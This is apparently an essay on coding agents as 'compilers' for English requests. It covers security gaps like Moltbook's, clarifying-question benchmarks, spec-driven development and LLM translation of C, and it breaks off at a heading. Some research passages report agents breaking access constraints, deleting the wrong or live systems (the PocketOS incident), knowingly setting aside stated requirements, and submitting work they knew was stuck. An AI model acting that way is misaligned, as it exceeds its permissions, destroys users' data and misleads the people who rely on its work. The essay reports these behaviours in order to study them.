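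Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, shows how a design decision can go unmade. Its founder said, "I didn't write a single line of code", as quoted in *Hacking Moltbook* by the security company Wiz. Wiz's researchers found within minutes that anyone could read and change the whole database, including 1.5 million login tokens and 35,000 e-mail addresses. Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a database service whose access key is meant to be visible in the web page. This is safe only if the owner has set up row-level security, which is a set of rules about who may see which records, and Moltbook had none. The repairs were finished a little over three hours after Wiz's first message on 31 January 2026.

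It is hard to say who decided that strangers could read Moltbook's private messages. The founder supplied a vision for the architecture, and the AI turned it into a database without access rules. Supabase's defaults at the time also made every new table reachable from the web. According to Snap's *Hardening the Data API*, a guide to the same database service, row-level security is on by default for tables created in the service's control panel, but anyone who creates tables with written commands, as a coding agent can, has to turn it on themselves. Each of these choices is defensible if somebody checks the result, and here apparently nobody did. Moltbook was not an isolated case, since Deng and colleagues cite a 2025 entry in the public register of vulnerabilities that describes inadequate row-level rules in sites built with Lovable.

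### How much the user can state

If omissions cause most of the trouble, people who are better at saying what they want should get better programs. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* tested this with 100 university students. Each student explored small sample applications, then had to reproduce or extend them by prompting a model, without seeing the code. Success had a correlation of 0.39 with scores on a computer science test and 0.29 with grades for a short essay. Together, the two explained about 21% of the variation in results. After the researchers controlled for general reasoning ability, the correlation for computer science fell to 0.28, and the one for writing fell to 0.19 and was no longer statistically significant.

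The students couldn't read the generated code, so knowing how to program must have helped in some other way, perhaps by making them better at breaking an application into parts and describing each one. The quality of their prompts, as graded by an expert, correlated with success at 0.48. The advantage of knowing how to program qualifies the claim that "everybody" can now program, though the study doesn't establish that computer science courses cause the improvement. The study also probably understates the problem of open decisions, because every decision had already been made in the sample applications and a banner showed students which features they had not yet tried. The owner of the rehearsal rooms has no finished cancellation page to copy and no banner pointing out the time zones.

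A more detailed prompt can also make the code less secure. Deng and colleagues found that a professional-sounding prompt with detailed technical instructions raised the rate of recurring flaws from 25.7% to 45.7%, the highest of any set-up in their experiment. Based on the agents' working notes, they think the agents followed the detailed text more literally and relied less on their own judgement about security. A person who specifies some of the decisions may therefore get less help with the rest. The experiment used situations that had already produced a flaw once, so these rates don't apply to programming in general, but the difference between the prompts is large.

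### Compilers, frameworks and contractors choose too

Making choices on the user's behalf does not by itself disqualify a translator. C compilers choose the order of some function calls, frameworks decide how long a login lasts, and a human contractor who received the booking request would have the same eight gaps to fill. The important differences are how much freedom the translator has and whether the user can find out what it chose.

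A C compiler has the least freedom, because the language definition limits its choices. Frameworks and services have more. No language definition prohibited Supabase's old default, which exposed private data when owners forgot to set access rules. But such a default is the same for every customer, and a programmer can look it up. Supabase (2026) announced on 28 April that it would change the default for new projects on 30 May and for existing ones on 30 October. It promised to e-mail the owners of every active project and designed an error message that shows which permission is missing. It explained that a person used to review each change to a database, but agents now create tables and often nobody checks. Because many people share a default, many can complain about it, and the company can correct it for all of them at once.

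A contractor has about as much freedom as a language model to decide what a request leaves open. Contracts and trade customs narrow that freedom somewhat, and a contractor who has built booking systems before will probably ask about the refund policy. If the contractor doesn't ask, the owner at least knows whom to contact when a customer complains about the fee.

A model's choices have no comparable published limits. Its defaults can be as regular as a framework's, as the figures for Stripe and bcrypt show, but outsiders have had to discover them by experiment. A new model can replace these defaults, as happened with Prisma and Drizzle, and some vary from run to run. The model's choices are easier to inspect than a contractor's habits in one respect, because the generated code records exactly what the program will do. But this is little help to people who don't read code, and even those who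 do can overlook an omission. On Moltbook, for example, strangers could read private messages because the code lacked a rule to prevent it.

An agent could make its choices much more visible by delivering the cancellation page with a list like the table above, giving its own answer to each question. An owner who accepted the page would then be making a real decision, at least about the gaps on the list. But the agent could list the time zone only if it noticed that choosing one was a decision.

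## How well do coding agents recover what was left unsaid?

Researchers have begun to measure how often agents notice such decisions and settle them as the user wanted. They start with a full set of requirements and hide some from the agent, which must guess the missing ones, work them out from the files it can see, or ask somebody. They then test the program against the full set. For the rehearsal rooms, the full requirements might allow a refund until the end of the day before the booking, in the room's time zone. The agent would see only "let customers cancel a booking and get a refund". A test would cancel a Saturday booking in Tokyo at 6 p.m. on Friday London time, when it is already Saturday in Tokyo, and check that the program refuses the refund.

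### What asking recovers

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 100 tasks based on jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Each job had paid at least $4,000. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, extracted 512 requirements that mattered for delivery, about five per task, from the original requests and the conversations between clients and freelancers.

The agent receives an incomplete request and a folder of files that contains some of the missing information. A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, plays the client. It has all the requirements but answers only what the agent asks, and a supervisor model checks each answer before the agent sees it. The agent may ask any number of questions. Once it stops asking, it must build the software without further contact, and it passes the task only if the software passes every hidden acceptance test.

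Li and colleagues ran two models, Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash, under three conditions. The table gives the share of tasks each model passed.

| Model | No questions allowed | After asking | Complete requirements supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The rise from 6% to 49% measures how much the information Luna got from the client helped. The rise from 49% to 75% measures the effect of what Luna still lacked or had misunderstood when it stopped asking. Luna failed the remaining 25% of tasks even when given every requirement, so those failures are mostly programming errors. In a run with questions, for example, Luna correctly explained that malformed data should cause an error, but its code first converted the data into a list, which turned an invalid empty input into a valid one. Only failures of this kind resemble a compiler bug, because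 a compiler starts from a text that already settles what the program may do.

The 6% understates how much Luna got right, because one wrong guess fails a whole task. Luna still met 37.5% of the individual requirements without asking, compared with 83% after asking. The agent also has to know how the tests will start the program and what form its output should take, which it learns from the files and the client. An agent that can't ask may therefore fail for choosing an output format that a human client might have accepted.

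Li and colleagues let nine models ask questions, and GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 67 of 100 tasks. Claude Opus 5 passed 63, a difference too small to rank the two with confidence. Astra may also have had an advantage, since it had extracted the requirements and helped write the tests. Nobody ran it with complete requirements, so it is unclear how many of its 33 failures came from missing information.

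The agents stopped asking too early, although they had no limit on questions. By the end of a typical conversation, the client had fully disclosed only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. When Li and colleagues gave the agents more opportunities to ask by letting them alternate between asking and coding, Luna's score fell from 49% to 26% and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. This is surprising, because some gaps become obvious only when somebody tries to write the code. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents mixed up their earlier assumptions with the client's later answers.

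### Knowing when to ask

The instructions in SWE-Clar tell the agent to ask about anything unclear before it starts. Noticing a gap halfway through the work is harder. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 300 programming and database tasks. In each task, annotators removed, made vague or contradicted three to five pieces of necessary information. One database task requires a count of "quick pit stops" but never defines "quick". The agent can send a question to a simulated colleague, who supplies the missing information if the question is about one of these gaps and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

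With all the information supplied, four models from early 2026 solved 75% to 89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide whether to ask for missing information, they solved 4% to 24%. A later version of the leaderboard, Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, ranks Claude Opus 4.7 first, with 28%. The scores are low partly because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking, so a sensible guess could not succeed, and missing a single gap was enough to fail. The benchmark therefore measures how agents perform when asking is essential, but not how often that happens in ordinary work.

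An agent could find every gap by asking about everything, so Trinh and colleagues also score the questions. Precision, P, is the share of questions that are about a real gap, and recall, R, is the share of gaps that the agent resolves by asking. The combined score is 2PR/(P + R). An agent that resolves four of five gaps but asks 50 questions has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%, which gives a score of 14.5%. On the programming tasks, no model resolved more than 36% of the gaps. The GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

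Questions about things the user has already stated are also a nuisance. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate ordinary computer programs, 53% of the models' 609 questions were about a requirement the user had stated, and only 24% were about one the user had omitted.

Often the agent shouldn't need to ask, because it can find the answer itself. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested this ability in 205 scenarios on a simulated iPhone, with no questions allowed. In one scenario, the user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that each of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud. Connecting the AirPods isn't enough, because the phone plays in stereo, which would give each listener only one channel, and its balance is set well to the right. An agent that checks the audio settings can find and fix both problems.

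The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the requirements in 48.3% of the scenarios. A common failure was acting without first checking the settings or the calendar. This was not a test of coding agents, and the models are now old. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter also dropped every scenario that all of their leading models passed, so these scores don't measure how often assistants fail in daily use. Newer models probably do better, but later models in the same family did not always score higher. GPT-5 passed 44.9% of the scenarios, while its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 passed 20.5% and 33.7%.

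### Finished work that breaks a rule

Some omissions are much harder for the user to notice than others. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 office and command-line tasks and blurred or left out one of the goal (what the agent should produce), the context (what it needs to know to produce it, such as which data source to use) or the constraints (limits on what it may do, such as which files it may open). They ran five models in each of four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and run the loop. Nobody answered the agents' questions in any of the 20,160 runs.

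They scored completion (doing the work) separately from compliance (keeping to the constraints). The scores in the table are averages over the blurred and omitted versions.

| What was unclear | Completion | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77% | 99% |
| Goal | 20% | 93% |
| Context | 26% | 92% |
| Constraints | 75% | 26% |

Unclear constraints lowered the agents' task completion rate by only 2.1 percentage points, but they lowered the compliance rate by 73.0 points. When the constraints were missing, the agents completed slightly more tasks than with full information, but none of those runs complied with the constraints.

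A user can tell when a report is missing or on the wrong subject, but a broken constraint may leave no trace in the result. In one AM-Bench task, the agent has to find three times for a customer meeting and draft the invitation. The result can look the same whether or not the agent opened a file of protected credentials along the way, and only the log of its actions shows the difference. Somebody who judges the work by trying it out, as vibe coders do, checks only whether the task was completed. The constraints in AM-Bench apply to the agent's conduct, not to the behaviour of a program it writes, but a missing permission check in a program is hard to notice for the same reason.

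The agents rarely asked about constraints, perhaps because nothing stopped them from finishing. Huang and colleagues estimate that even if every agent that asked a question had then done as well as it would have with full information, average compliance in these runs would have risen only to about 30%.

The 73-point figure probably overstates the effect of forgetting to mention a rule. In the meeting task, the version without the constraint also included an instruction to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful". It left out the warning that the forbidden file exposed credentials, and described the file as "the complete validation packet for this task". An agent that opened the file was following its instructions, but Huang and colleagues still counted this as a violation because they scored every version against the original rules.

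Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, found similar behaviour when agents maintain software systems by deleting old files, undoing releases and restarting services. They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each of 69 tasks, from fully explicit to very vague. A vague version might tell the agent to remove "the old one" when several things fit that description. Across five combinations of model and harness, agents changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted. They were hardly more cautious when there were signs that a mistake would affect a shared, live system. Ji and colleagues had switched off the step in which a person confirms each action, so these figures describe agents working unsupervised. They cite an incident at PocketOS, where an agent meant to be working on a test system reportedly deleted the company's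 live database and its backups.

### Setting aside a stated requirement

Users can't prevent all of these failures by writing more. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes cases in which an agent considers a way to meet a stated requirement but then commits to a choice that doesn't meet it. Wang and Zhang call this "specification satisficing", after Herbert Simon's word for accepting an option that is good enough.

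Their definition of satisficing compares what follows from the task description, D, with what follows from B, the agent's premises when it commits to a choice. The agent satisfices on a requirement r in D if it considers a choice that meets r given D, but commits to another that does not, and accepts that one because it meets r given B. The agent must therefore have added a premise that D doesn't support.

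In the paper's main example, the agent had to extend cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into structured objects. When some fields fail to convert, a new method called `refine` should repair them with new data "while preserving structured fields", meaning the fields that had converted properly. The agent first planned to apply the new data only to the failed fields, which would have been right. It then decided to merge the new data with the whole original input, which could overwrite good fields. In its reasoning, the agent called this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The finished code failed two of 69 tests.

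This is a mistranslation in the sense that matters for compilers, because someone with only the requirement and the program could show that the program was wrong by pointing to the overwritten field, without asking what the requester meant.

Wang and Zhang sort the agents' reasons into four types:

- The requirement can be read another way.
- Some of the situations it covers will never arise.
- A weaker version is good enough.
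- It conflicts with another requirement.

On 113 long programming tasks, agents reported such reasoning in 61 tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna and 105 with DeepSeek V4 Flash. The agents made these reports before writing any code, and the counts include cases where an agent was still undecided. The counts don't measure how many of the finished programs broke a requirement. Two other AI agents labelled the reports, and a human author checked only the cases where the two disagreed.

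Wang and Zhang also use the reports to correct the agent's work. Just before the agent starts to code, they send it a message that appears to come from the task's writers, who might revise the task. The message asks where the agent has concluded that a requirement could be handled differently. A second message withdraws this story and tells the agent to check each reported choice against the unchanged task. This raised the share of tasks that Luna solved from 44% to 50%. Having Luna criticise and revise its own work in the usual way raised it to only 46% and cost more than twice as much. When Wang and Zhang asked about departures from the task without the story about revising it, Luna did no better than with no intervention. An agent that has accepted a choice apparently has little to report when asked to look for mistakes, but it can often report the same choice as a suggestion. The method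 can't reveal a decision that the agent never considered.

### Whose requirements the tests enforce

The simulated client in SWE-Clar and the simulated colleague in HiL-Bench have the right answer before the agent asks, but human clients often don't. The owner of the rehearsal rooms might answer a question about time zones with "whatever is normal", then object after seeing the result. In the Upwork conversations behind SWE-Clar, about 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came up later.

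*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) compared simulated users with the real users in 89 recorded sessions with coding agents. When a simulator had only a list of what the user wanted, it asked for something earlier than the real user did in 77.5% of its sessions, and its replies scored 26 out of 100 for similarity to the real ones. A simulator that also tracked what had led the user to raise or drop each wish scored 49, still far from a faithful copy.

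It is hard to tell whether simulated clients make agents look better or worse than they are. Asking questions helps more with a client who knows every answer than it would with the owner of the rehearsal rooms. But the client in SWE-Clar volunteers nothing, while a human client who sees a half-finished page may complain without being asked.

The tests have a related weakness, because they treat one set of requirements as the only right one. Li and colleagues checked that their tests accept a second program with the same required behaviour and reject a deliberately faulty program for each task. An agent can therefore pass with different code, but it is penalised for different behaviour even where the client would have been just as happy with it, so the scores may understate how often an agent's guess would have satisfied the client. The tests also miss any expectation that nobody wrote down,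 so a program that passes them all might still surprise the client.

### Questions and error messages

Compilers also receive texts that they can't translate as they stand. If a C program uses a variable without declaring it, the C standard requires every C compiler to report this, and the programmer can look up the rule.

No such rule determines when a coding agent asks a question. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu et al., 2026) tested commercial coding agents on tasks from HiL-Bench, first with their ordinary instructions and then with new ones. Codex, running GPT-5.5, at first solved 7% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When its instructions insisted that it must ask questions and would fail otherwise, it solved 53%, and its average number of questions per run rose from 0.5 to 4.7. Similar wording raised Claude Code's score only from 3% to 12%, and the best instructions found for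 it raised the score to 15%. The same request can therefore lead to a question or a silent guess, depending on the agent and on instructions that the user may never have seen.

An agent can also ask about a missing requirement, such as how much of the price to refund. A C compiler can't report that omission, because C has no rule about refunds. A good question from an agent is more valuable than most error messages, but the user can't count on getting one.

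Some researchers are looking for something more like a rule for deciding what to ask. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) proposes searching for unusual cases in which plausible readings of the requirements call for different behaviour, and asking about those. The Londoner who cancels a room in Tokyo would be such a case. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a system that first collects possible questions, then checks whether each is relevant and still open. With four models, it chose questions better than methods that leave the decision to the model. Neither approach depends on the model being uncertain, but both can miss a reading that the search never produces.

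*From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) tests a simpler rule on agents that set up engineering design calculations from a written brief. The agent may ask only about items it has marked as "assumed". When the main agent could ask freely, it corrected all six of its remaining misreadings, but it also asked 45 questions about briefs that left nothing out. The rule stopped the needless questions but led to three fewer correct results, because the agent did not ask about items it had marked.

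A stricter rule, so far untested, would block the release of a design until somebody had resolved every marked assumption that could change it. This would work much like a compiler error, since the agent could not continue. But it would still depend on the agent to mark its assumptions. A C compiler finds an undeclared variable by checking each name against the program's declarations. An agent designing a cancellation page can't make a similar check, because nobody has a complete list of the decisions involved.

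## Can a written specification replace source code as the thing people maintain?

An agent would have less to guess if somebody had already written down the decisions behind a cancellation page, such as the deadline and the time zone. Many developers now produce such a specification before an agent writes any code, and some hope to keep only that. They would treat the generated code as C programmers treat a compiled file, which anyone can delete and rebuild from its source. In *The Deletion Test*, Fowler proposes imagining that the whole source folder has been deleted too, and asking what would survive. According to *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026), an agent can regenerate the code, while the specification is "the stable artifact", so reviewers should check the specification instead of every generated line.

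### From a request to a specification and code

GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) introduced Spec Kit, an open-source toolkit that takes a coding agent through a fixed series of steps. The developer starts each step with a typed command:

1. The developer records principles that apply to the whole project in a file called the constitution.
2. The developer describes what to build and why, and the agent expands this into a full specification.
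3. The developer gives technical direction, and the agent writes a plan.
4. The agent breaks the plan down into tasks.
5. The agent carries out the tasks by writing code.

The owner of the rehearsal rooms could still begin with one sentence about cancellations and refunds. In step 2, before any code exists, the agent would fill most of the gaps in English, so the owner could correct a wrong deadline by editing a line. This helps only with decisions that the specification mentions.

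Amazon's tool Kiro uses three documents. The first lists requirements as short "user stories" with conditions for accepting the work, the second describes the design, and the third lists tasks that refer back to the numbered requirements. Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, tried Kiro on a small bug and got four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. Spec Kit gave her so many repetitive files that she would rather have reviewed code. Its agent also mistook notes about existing classes for a new specification and wrote the classes again. She tested the tools in September 2025, and they have probably improved since.

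Böckeler distinguishes three ways of using a specification. In "spec-first" work, people write one for the task at hand and then stop using it. In "spec-anchored" work, they keep it beside the code and update both. In "spec-as-source" work, they edit only the specification. She places Kiro in the first group and, more tentatively, Spec Kit too, because it seems to keep a specification for the life of a change rather than of a feature. In that group, the code remains what people maintain.

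If people keep both a specification and code, the two can stop matching. *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (2026) describes a tool that compares them whenever someone commits a change. It checks, for example, that every file belongs to some part of the specification and that every part marked as done has test evidence. The check uses no language model, so it gives the same result each time, and it blocks changes that fail. It can detect missing test evidence, but it would not catch an incorrect refund if no test covered refunds.

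When Böckeler tried Tessl, it was exploring the third approach. Each specification produced one code file, which began with a comment telling people not to edit it. She generated code several times from the same specification and got different results, then made the specification more and more detailed to reduce the differences. CodeSpeak's *Spec-Driven Code Evolution* makes the same promise as Tessl: "You maintain the spec, not the code."

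### A library without code

Drew Breunig took the idea further by publishing a library that contains no code, though a library is normally a package of functions for other programs to use. The library, whenwords, turns computer timestamps into phrases such as "five hours ago". Breunig (2026) recalls in *the spec driven development triangle* that the quality of Claude Opus 4.5's code had raised the question of why people still needed to share code.

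The library consists mainly of a specification and a file of tests, each giving an input and the expected output. According to a copy at ecosyste.ms, its instructions are a short prompt to paste into any coding agent. The agent must read the specification, turn the test file into tests in the user's chosen language, write five functions, and run the tests until they all pass.

Breunig (2026), in *All You Need is Specs?*, also explains where this stops being practical. After a change to the specification, somebody would have to check whether whenwords still worked in every language and with every agent, which would mean 80 builds for four agents and 20 languages. Whenwords had 125 tests, while the database SQLite had 51,445, and Breunig would not build on a database that existed only as a specification. Bugs would also be harder to track down, because two users of the same version may be running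 different code.

### Do separate builds behave alike?

People can maintain a written specification instead of source code if the specification is exact enough. In *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code*, Di Santi (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna build two small programs ten times each, without showing it any earlier build. One program calculates the price of an order, and the other decides who may access what. Luna wrote them in LLVM IR, the compiler's intermediate language, which few people would want to maintain by hand. All 20 builds passed all their tests, 1,013 for each pricing program and 1,020 for each access program.

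The pricing specification leaves little room for interpretation. It requires amounts in whole cents and "banker's rounding", which rounds a half to the nearest even number. A 5% discount on an order of $1,000.10 (100,010 cents) comes to 5,000.5 cents, which rounds to 5,000. The rounding taught in school would give 5,001. A stranger could use the specification to show that a program returning 5,001 was wrong.

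Ten successes are too few to rule out occasional failures, and the tests cover only what Di Santi thought to specify. The specification requires each quantity to be at least 1, but doesn't define what the program should do with an order whose quantity is 0. If all ten builds rejected such an order, the agreement would come from Luna's tendencies rather than the specification.

Shared habits can also produce the same mistakes in different builds. In *AfterVibe*, Paltenghi and Chandra (2026) took 72 code changes that developers at a company had made with a coding agent. A model wrote a specification of each change from the conversation and the code. A fresh agent then rebuilt each change three times from its specification and the rest of the codebase. Paltenghi and Chandra scored the results from 0 to 6, using tests, a list of required behaviours and an overall comparison. Average scores were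 stable across the three rounds, at 5.06, 4.87 and 4.99, but only 54% of the graded builds in the first round passed every check.

When two builds from one specification both failed, their code was nearly as similar (0.86 on a scale where 1 means identical) as when both passed (0.89). Paltenghi and Chandra conclude that gaps in a specification lead separate agents to the same wrong solution. Nogueira and colleagues likewise found that programs were especially likely to fail together on unusual inputs. Agreement among builds from one model is therefore weak evidence that the specification determines how the program should behave, and a new model might interpret it differently.

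### Questions before code

In OSFoundry, a system for building and changing operating systems, an agent questions the developer before any new code is written. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSFOUNDRY*, call this method "grilling". The agent reads the developer's request and any existing code, then asks about missing or conflicting information. After each answer, it rereads the code, which may raise new questions. The questioning ends when the agent and developer agree on the intended behaviour, the limits of the task and the constraints that the system imposes.

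The agent then writes a specification divided into modules. For each module, it records what must be true before and after each operation, what the module relies on from other modules and guarantees to them, and how it shares data with code running at the same time. The specification can also prescribe a method. For example, "Return a free page of memory" allows either one list of free pages for the whole machine or a separate list for each processor. Both are correct, but separate lists are faster when several processors need memory at once, so a developer who cares about speed must specify them.

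Zhang and colleagues tested this on xv6, a small teaching operating system. An agent wrote a specification from the existing code, and a developer resolved the open points. Another agent then used the specification, about 8,000 lines long, to generate all 259 modules in 13,000 lines of C. The resulting system booted and passed all 70 functional tests. In a separate comparison, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-Plus each generated every module, and a model used as a judge rated all the versions equivalent to the originals.

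Two different models succeeded, which suggests that the result did not depend only on the quirks of one model. The models may have been trained on xv6's code, which is public, but they did worse when given an ordinary prose description instead of the specification, even when they were also given the source code of the modules that each new module depended on.

Questioning can't reveal a requirement that neither side notices, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much it helps. They turned it off when they compared OSFoundry with Codex on 11 Linux bugs. Both systems used GPT-5.5, and OSFoundry fixed nine of the bugs while Codex fixed five. In one of OSFoundry's failures, the correct fix had to ensure that a name stored on disk began immediately after a fixed header, but OSFoundry checked only that the name began somewhere inside the record. The resulting program avoided reading outside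 the record but could still read the name from the wrong place.

### One sentence changes

Suppose the rehearsal rooms have this specification:

1. A customer can cancel a booking until the end of the day before it, in the room's time zone.
2. The customer gets back the full price.
3. The owner's page lists all bookings.

An agent builds the program, including this Python function:

```python
def cancel(booking):
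    send_refund(booking, booking.price)
    booking.status = "cancelled"
```

The owner later changes the second sentence to "The customer gets back 90% of the price" and has an agent rebuild everything from the specification. The new program contains this version:

```python
def cancel(booking):
    send_refund(booking, booking.price * 90 // 100)
    bookings.remove(booking)
```

The refund is right, but cancelled bookings have disappeared from the owner's page. The first program kept them and marked them as cancelled, and the owner may have used them to see who cancels often. Nothing in the specification covers whether the page should show cancelled bookings. Its third sentence has not changed, and both programs satisfy it because "all bookings" can include cancelled ones or not. A guarantee that each build is faithful to its specification would not prevent the change, because it doesn't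 require the build to behave like the previous program.

Stored data can make the problem worse. The old program marked some bookings in the database as "cancelled". If the new program ignores that mark, it will treat them as current and show free rooms as occupied. Di Santi calls the loss of such decisions "Regeneration Amnesia" and leaves both stored data and edited specifications to future work.

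Now suppose the program is in C and the programmer edits only the line that sets the refund. The line that marks the booking as cancelled is still in the source, so the compiled program must still mark it. The edit can affect other parts of the program, such as a monthly report that adds up refunds, but these effects follow from the source and a programmer can trace them. Apart from these effects, recompiling can change only the choices that C leaves to the compiler, such as the order in which `f()` and `g()` run, whereas a rebuild from English can change anything the specification leaves open.

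The example is invented, but researchers have observed elements of it. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026), minor changes in wording, such as replacing "find minimum" with "smallest possible", sometimes led a small model to use a different algorithm. The study traced cases in which such a change turned a wrong program into a correct one, so the side effects can be helpful.

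Onagh and Nayebi (2026) studied a change of requirement in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*. They had 72 people write programs with GPT-4o. Half worked on a function that suggests meeting times and then received a new rule that Friday meetings must not start after 15:00. The original description gave the function a list of the day's events and a duration, but no day of the week, so the new rule could also require changing the function's inputs.

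Some revised programs failed tests they had passed before. This was more common among participants who had written the most detailed specifications, though each of their affected programs lost less working behaviour. Writing more down still helped considerably, as these participants had made 47% fewer errors on the hidden tests than those who wrote no specification. The participants were also revising code they had kept, which protects unrelated behaviour better than rebuilding the program from nothing.

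### How much the tests hold in place

Defenders of specifications have a good reply to the cancellation example, which is to add a test that a cancelled booking stays on the owner's page. Any rebuild that removes the booking will then fail that test. Willison (2026), commenting on whenwords, finds it "pretty astonishing" how far agents can get with good tests that don't depend on a programming language. *Regenerative Software* proposes choosing between competing programs by evaluating them, instead of trusting whoever wrote them.

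In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) measured how much access to tests affects how closely coding agents reproduce a program's behaviour. They gave agents a working web table and asked for a reusable library in a different framework that behaved the same way. The specification was a running program, so the vagueness of English played no part. Six builds without access to the researchers' tests matched between 148 and 189 of 222 behaviours. Another 12 had access to the tests, and the 11 that used them matched 221 or 222.

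The tests made the builds alike only in the behavior they checked. They ran against a demonstration page, and in seven of the 11 builds the agent put at least one of four main features directly into that page, leaving the library's version unused or missing. One build had no library at all. All seven scored at least 221, even though parts of the library would have been useless or missing for anyone who wanted to reuse it.

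Agents can also write tests, but not yet strong ones. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) had agents write programs and tests from specifications, then repeatedly corrected the specifications where they had caused failures. The programs improved and more of the tests were valid, but the tests still caught few of the faults the researchers had planted. *Disposable Implementations* (Treude, 2026) describes a project in which agents replaced about half a million lines of code. The team threw away the first generated test suite because it checked nothing.

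Treude also gives an example of what tests can miss. After the service fails in use, somebody adds a safeguard to the code that retries a transaction, but nobody documents or tests it. An agent later rebuilds the service from its specification without the safeguard, and every test still passes.

### What has to survive

Most tools avoid that loss by keeping the code. When somebody edits a CodeSpeak specification, an agent turns the difference between the old and new texts into a change to the existing code. OSFoundry updates only the affected modules and any others that depend on a changed guarantee. Zhang and colleagues used this method to add a graphical interface to their system, which still passed its 70 original tests. In the rehearsal-room example, an agent that changed only the refund line would leave cancelled bookings on the page.

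Generated code is no longer disposable once it contains repairs that are missing from the specification. CodeSpeak has a separate command for fixing a bug in the code when the specification is right, and it leaves the specification unchanged. Somebody who deleted the repaired code and rebuilt it from the specification might get the bug back. A C programmer makes the correction in the source, so it survives every later compilation.

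By Fowler's deletion test, the source is therefore whatever people cannot delete and get back. For whenwords, that is the specification and the tests. For the rebuilt changes in *AfterVibe*, it also includes the surrounding codebase, because Paltenghi and Chandra deliberately left out facts that an agent could discover there. The half-million-line replacement that Treude describes used the old code, including its bugs, as its specification. For the rehearsal rooms, the source also includes the database.

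CodeSpeak says its specifications are a fifth to a tenth of the length of the code, but they can be that short partly because the agent and the existing code supply the rest. Treude reports that Bartz-Beielstein deleted a 239-line module and had Claude Opus 5.5 rebuild it three times. All three versions passed the module's 37 evaluations. But the records that made this possible came to 805 lines, more than three times the length of the module, and 453 of those lines were evaluation code.

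People have stopped maintaining source code before. Di Santi describes GeneXus, a commercial tool whose users maintained a formal model of their business data and rules. GeneXus generated programs from the model in COBOL, Java and other languages, and users did not read the generated code. This worked because the model had a fixed form and a deterministic generator translated it by known rules. English specifications can describe far more kinds of software, but they lack that fixed form. For a small and exact task such as pricing an order, people may need to keep only a specification and its tests. For most other software, they would also have to keep the code, or work out which of its behaviors nobody has written down.

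## Can a language model be a stage in a true compiler?

A language model can translate from C instead of English. The definition of C then determines whether the translation is wrong, and a validator of the kind Leroy describes can check the translation.

### From C to assembly

*The New Compiler Stack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts 159 studies of language models and compilers by the job the model does. A "selector" only picks from transformations that an ordinary compiler already offers, so a poor choice may make a program slow but should not make it wrong. A "generator" writes a tool that transforms code, and people can inspect the tool before they use it. A "translator" writes the new code directly, so its mistakes can end up in the finished program. People who call a model a compiler are usually thinking of a translator.

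Language models have quickly improved at translating C to assembly. In 2021, a model's output scored 90.2 out of 100 for textual similarity to a real compiler's, but only 32.8% of its translations of 64 small programs behaved correctly. By 2024, a larger model with special training reached 91.7% on ExeBench, a large collection of C functions with tests. *LEGO-Compiler* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) exceeded 99% with several general-purpose models and no special training.

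LEGO-Compiler divides the work much as an ordinary compiler does. The model gives every variable a unique name, works out how the data fits into memory and assigns each variable a place. It then splits the function into blocks, translates each block separately and joins the results. Zhang and colleagues prove that correct translations of the blocks combine into a correct whole, but only tests check the translations themselves. The finished function must give the right output for ten test inputs. If anything fails, the error goes back to the model for another attempt, up to five times.

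With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, 99.7% of a sample of 2,000 functions passed. The system also handled 94 of 96 functions from standard benchmark programs. On random programs from Csmith, the tool that exposed hundreds of bugs in C compilers, it handled only 25 of 40. In one kind of failure, the C program assigns a 16-bit variable a number too large for it. A compiler such as gcc keeps only the last 16 bits, but the models put the whole number into an instruction that has room for only 16 bits.

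The 99.7% pass rate doesn't show how many of the functions that passed are still wrong on inputs outside the ten tests. Those errors matter more to a user than the failures, which are harmless because the tests caught them. The pass rate is weaker evidence still because the model used failures on the same tests to repair its work. Any such error would clearly be a mistranslation, so the model is doing a compiler's job, but there is little evidence that it does the job reliably.

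Proofs can replace the tests, as they did in Kim and colleagues' study on translating C into Rust. *ForTress* (2026), a paper on translating Fortran into Python with a model, says that using such results in production still depends on people having checked that the formal rules match how the languages behave.

So a model can be the translating stage of a C compiler. This gains little, because good C compilers already exist and the programmer still has to write C. People who program in English want to say what they need and leave the method to the machine.

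### A language without instructions

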